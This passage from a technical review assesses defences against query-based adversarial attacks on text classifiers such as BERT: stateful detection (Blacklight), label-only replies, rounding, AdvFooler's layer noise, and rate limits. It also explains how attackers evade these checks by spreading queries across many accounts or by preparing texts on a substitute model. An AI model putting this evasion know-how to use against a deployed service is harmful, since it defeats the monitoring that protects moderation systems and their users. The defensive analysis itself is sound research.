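Moraffah and Liu cite no study for the claim about word-level attacks and ran no detector themselves. To support the comparison of budgets, they give two figures for TextFooler on IMDB, 1,130 and 750 queries, but the second is for the hashing attack by Maheshwary and colleagues.

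Blacklight's results, published two years earlier, contradict the premise that a small number of queries hides an attack. TextFooler needed an average of 669 queries on IMDB, and Blacklight flagged it at the second query. A simple counter might miss 669 queries from a busy customer, but a stateful detector compares each query with earlier ones for similarity.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if the premise were true. S2B2 rewrites whole texts, so its queries may resemble one another less than TextFooler's do. That could make it harder to detect, though not for the reason Moraffah and Liu give, and only a test could show whether it does.

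### Giving the attacker less information

A service can also make each reply less useful to an attacker. The simplest way is to return only the label, which leaves accuracy unchanged. But honest users then lose the probabilities too, and a moderation team may need them to decide which posts a person should check.

Hiding probabilities slows attackers but doesn't stop them. In the Blacklight tests without a detector, the label-only attack succeeded on every review, although it made about seven times as many queries as TextFooler. Yu and colleagues gave label-only and score-based attacks the same budget of 2,000 queries. TextHacker, which uses only labels, beat the better of two score-based attacks in 12 of 15 tests. Against BERT on IMDB, it succeeded on 81.5% of reviews, compared with 60.3% for particle swarm. Both score-based attacks are population-based and use many queries, so the test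 doesn't show that labels are as useful as probabilities.

Rounding the probabilities is a milder option. If a service rounds to the nearest ten percentage points, an attacker can't see that a swap lowered the probability from 93% to 91%, but can still see a drop from 90% to 60%. The closest evidence is that TextFooler fooled the masking defence RanMASK less often when RanMASK returned vote shares instead of averaged scores. Vote shares aren't the same as rounded probabilities, so the benefit of rounding remains uncertain.

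### Adding noise inside the model

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, randomise the numbers that a model passes from one layer to the next. Their defence, AdvFooler, needs no retraining. If z is the input to a layer h, the layer computes

h(z + ε), where ε ~ N(0, νI)

Here ε is fresh random noise for each layer and each query, and ν sets its strength. The noise makes it harder to measure how important a word is. Suppose two words have true importance scores of 0.30 and 0.20, and the noise in each reply has a standard deviation of 0.10. The difference between the two measured scores then has a standard deviation of about 0.14, so the attack ranks the words in the wrong order 24% of the time. In one news text, "Airlines" was the most important word without noise, but "Yesterday" appeared to be with it.

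Hoang and colleagues compared AdvFooler with the voting defences SAFER and RanMASK, and with TMD, which moves a text's internal representation closer to those of normal texts. These are the results for BERT under attack by TextFooler:

| Defence | AG News: accuracy | AG News: success | AG News: queries | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: success | IMDB: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 60.9% | 317 | 92.1% | 87.2% | 439 |
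| SAFER | 94.4% | 50.1% | 333 | 92.1% | 45.6% | 1,262 |
| RanMASK | 90.1% | 38.9% | 512 | 92.6% | 61.1% | 2,392 |
| TMD | 94.4% | 44.8% | 745 | 92.1% | 51.4% | 2,736 |
| AdvFooler | 93.7% | 45.9% | 701 | 91.9% | 47.3% | 2,759 |

On IMDB, AdvFooler cuts TextFooler's success by 40 percentage points and raises its query count more than sixfold. Ranking the words takes the same number of queries with or without AdvFooler, so the extra queries come from testing replacements. The effect is weaker on AG News, where BERT-Attack's success falls only from 50.6% to 42.9%.

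AdvFooler's main advantage over voting is speed. Classifying the IMDB test set took 75 seconds without a defence, 77 with AdvFooler and 1,772 with SAFER, though SAFER was slightly better at stopping TextFooler on that dataset.

Hoang and colleagues say they chose the noise so that accuracy would fall by at most 1%, but for BERT on AG News it falls by 1.5 points. The paper lists a drop of 0.5 points, apparently because it compares AdvFooler's accuracy on the whole test set with undefended BERT's 94.2% accuracy on the 1,000 texts chosen for the attacks.

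Noise also disrupts label-only attacks. Close to the decision boundary, the label can change by chance, so an attack may keep a text that fooled the model only once. Hoang and colleagues therefore sent each supposed success five more times and used the most frequent label. The last column is calculated from the accuracy under attack and the success rate:

| Noise setting | Label-only success | Accuracy before the attack |
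|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 94.2% |
| 0.7 | 15.4% | 93.1% |
| 0.9 | 9.5% | 92.0% |
| 1.1 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

The strongest setting prevents most of the attacks but lowers accuracy by about three points. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many attacks the service expects, because the lower accuracy affects ordinary users every day.

Noise also works well with adversarial training. For a BERT model trained with FreeLB, which alters word vectors during training, adding AdvFooler raised accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler from 28.9% to 50.3%. Hoang and colleagues didn't test attackers who adapt to the noise, so all these figures may overstate the protection against attackers who do.

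### Rate limits and multiple accounts

A rate limit works best against attacks that need many queries. The table shows how long an attack on one review would take with a limit of 100 queries per account per day, using average query counts from the tests:

| Attack | Queries | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LBA, short review | 50 | 1 day | 1 day |
| TextFooler, IMDB | 439 | 5 days | 1 day |
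| TextFooler against AdvFooler, IMDB | 2,759 | 28 days | 3 days |
| Label-only genetic algorithm, IMDB | 4,642 | 47 days | 5 days |

Noise and rate limits reinforce each other, because noise forces the attacker to send more queries, which turns a delay of days into one of weeks. But the limit doesn't affect LBA, which can fool BERT on most short reviews with 50 queries each. A limit low enough to stop LBA would also inconvenience many ordinary users.

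Using more accounts removes most of the delay. It also undermines detectors that close an account after an alarm, since the attacker can continue from another. Li and colleagues found that two earlier detectors flagged only 0.8% to 2.1% of an attack's queries. Blacklight compares queries across all accounts and rejects each match, so switching accounts doesn't help the attacker. *AdvQDet* (2024), which presents a later detector, also describes Blacklight as robust to attackers with many accounts.

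Comparing texts across accounts can cause false alarms, for example when two strangers quote the same press release. Monitoring each account separately avoids this, but a company that only supplies the model may be unable to do it. If a forum sends all its members' posts through one business account, the supplier can't tell which member wrote which post. The forum can, so it is better placed to set limits for each member, while the supplier can look for similar texts across all its customers.

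Neither can detect queries that an attacker sends to a different model. An attacker who prepares the text entirely on a substitute model may send the real service only the finished version, which leaves no stream of queries to examine.
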